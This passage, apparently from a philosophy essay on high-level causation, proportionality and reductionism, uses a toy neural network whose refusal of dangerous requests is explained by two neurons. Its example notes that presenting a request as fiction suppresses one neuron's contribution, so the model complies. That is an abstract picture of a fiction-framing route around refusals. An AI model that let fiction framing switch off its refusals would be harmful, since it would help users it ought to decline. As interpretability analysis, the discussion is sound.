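*Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* connects Yablo's idea with causal feature learning, a machine learning method for constructing variables. The method groups low-level states that have the same effect when someone sets them. For ordinary requests, it would group (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2) and leave (0, 0) on its own, giving the variable "dangerous". For requests presented as fiction, it would group (2, 0) with the harmless state (0, 0), because the model complies in both cases. The best high-level variable would then be whether b is active.

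Conditional irrelevance is a much stronger requirement than multiple realizability. Woodward (2023), in *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism*, imagines that everyday psychology is true of humans and of silicon-based Martians, but only while their brains are in very special conditions. Any small change to the wiring would make the generalizations of everyday psychology fail. Everyday psychology would be multiply realizable, but we would have to study both kinds of brain to know when it applied. So we can learn little about whether a higher level is autonomous just by counting its realizers.

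Irrelevance can also be approximate. In Robertson's version of the pigeon, the bird pecks at every red target except those that reflect light of exactly 653 nanometres. Robertson calls such an exceptional realizer a deviant microstate. We can restore exact irrelevance by excluding that wavelength, much as we had to limit the size of the inputs to the equality network. But we may need lower-level research to learn which realizers to exclude.

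Whether low-level details are irrelevant depends on the effect being explained, so one fact about a system can be autonomous while a closely related one is not. In Robertson's example, evolutionary biology can explain without quantum mechanics why the European robin migrates, but explaining how it navigates requires quantum mechanics. Similarly, a network's algorithm may be enough to explain its usual answers but not its mistakes.

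Woodward uses the same point against Polger and Shapiro, who took the rewired ferrets' weaker vision as evidence of a different function. He replies that water and oil obey equations of the same form even though they differ in viscosity, and that a difference in one effect doesn't cancel a similarity in another. This is a good reply if we want to explain the visual tasks that rewired and ordinary ferrets can both do, but the difference between their brains matters for explaining fine discrimination.

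### Explaining one case or a whole population

Ross uses an interventionist account like Woodward's to criticize Sober's claim that lower-level detail is at worst more than we wanted to hear. Ross grants that a particular carcinogen can explain one person's lung cancer, but argues that any single carcinogen accounts for too few cases to explain lung cancer across a population. Smoking has a broader scope because changing whether people smoke would affect most cases, whichever carcinogen is responsible.

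One way to measure scope is the percentage of variation that a cause explains, which is the square of its correlation with the effect. Among the 1,000 ordinary requests, a is active for 10% and the model refuses 20%, including all of those. The share of the variation in refusals that a explains is

(0.1 − 0.1 · 0.2)² / (0.1 · 0.9 · 0.2 · 0.8) = 0.44

So *a* explains 44%, while "dangerous" explains 100%. This supports Ross's claim that the higher-level explanation can be objectively better, not just preferred, once we have decided to explain refusals in general.

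However, a reductionist can cite both neurons, and a + b also explains 100%. Ross objects to such lists because scientists rarely explain a disease by listing hundreds of mutations, it is unclear what intervening on a list would mean, and a list doesn't explain why different causes have the same effect. These objections are fair for retinitis pigmentosa but weaker for our model. Its list has only two items, we can set either neuron directly, and the formula for the refusal score shows why they have the same effect. Woodward also accepts that a complete list of shades, with the pigeon's response to each, would represent its behaviour as well as "red" does, so under proportionality we may use the coarser variable but don't have to.

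According to Ross, the factor with the broadest scope may be a gene product, a cell or a whole behaviour, so we have to find its level case by case rather than assume that higher levels are always better. In our model, that factor is the sum a + b, which is already a lower-level property.

### Whether each side can accept the other's point

A reductionist can reply that the lower-level details we leave out explain why the differences between realizers don't matter. We can ignore the difference between (2, 0) and (0, 2) in ordinary requests because both neurons have a weight of 1 and f is 0. With other weights, the difference would matter.

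Autonomists reply that "Why did the model refuse this request?" and "Why does it refuse whichever neuron is active?" are different questions. The answer to the second is in the weights, but an answer to the first need not mention them. If every explanation had to show why the details it omits don't matter, an explanation of a refusal would also have to cover the chip's electronics, which explain why the weights have their usual effects.

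Reductionists can accept this answer because they can derive conditional irrelevance from the weights. Robertson argues that even a complete reduction would not threaten that irrelevance. The reduction would only show which details matter. Kim could also accept the answer, because his causal inheritance principle allows two realizers to have different causal powers overall and still produce the same effect in ordinary requests.

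Woodward and Robertson, in turn, accept the reductionist's point. *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism* argues that autonomy needs an explanation, and discusses how Robert Batterman finds one for fluids and solids at scales between single molecules and the whole material. Fodor would find the reductionist's point harder to accept, because he would have to stop treating the irrelevance of the realizers as a sign that the higher level is irreducible. Woodward reads him as requiring that a special science's success have no lower-level explanation. That is too harsh on Fodor's view in 1974, when he expected physical explanations of how events conform to special-science laws, but it is closer to his view in 1997, when he could not imagine why such laws hold.

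The two sides may still disagree about which explanation of a network is better. Part of Woodward's case for higher-level explanations is that we usually have no alternative. Nobody can derive the behaviour of the stock market from particle physics, and merely saying that a derivation exists doesn't explain that behaviour. Even Richard Feynman, who helped create the theory of how electrons behave, said in the 1950s that he didn't understand superconductivity.

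Neural networks are different, because running one is a complete lower-level derivation of its output. Woodward allows that a derivation can count as an explanation even if people can't follow it. So an autonomist can't object that the lower-level explanation of a network is unavailable. A better objection is that one run shows what happens for one input, whereas an explanation should show how the output would change if the input or the internal states were different. Geiger and colleagues apply this view of explanation when they use causal abstraction to study networks. Nobody can run every variation of a large model, and a variable that makes most variations irrelevant is more informative than a long record of activations.

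We still need evidence that the variations don't matter to the effect we are explaining. Someone who had tested our model only on ordinary requests could explain every refusal with "dangerous" and would have no reason to expect trouble with fiction unless they looked at the weights, where f reduces the contribution of a but not of b.
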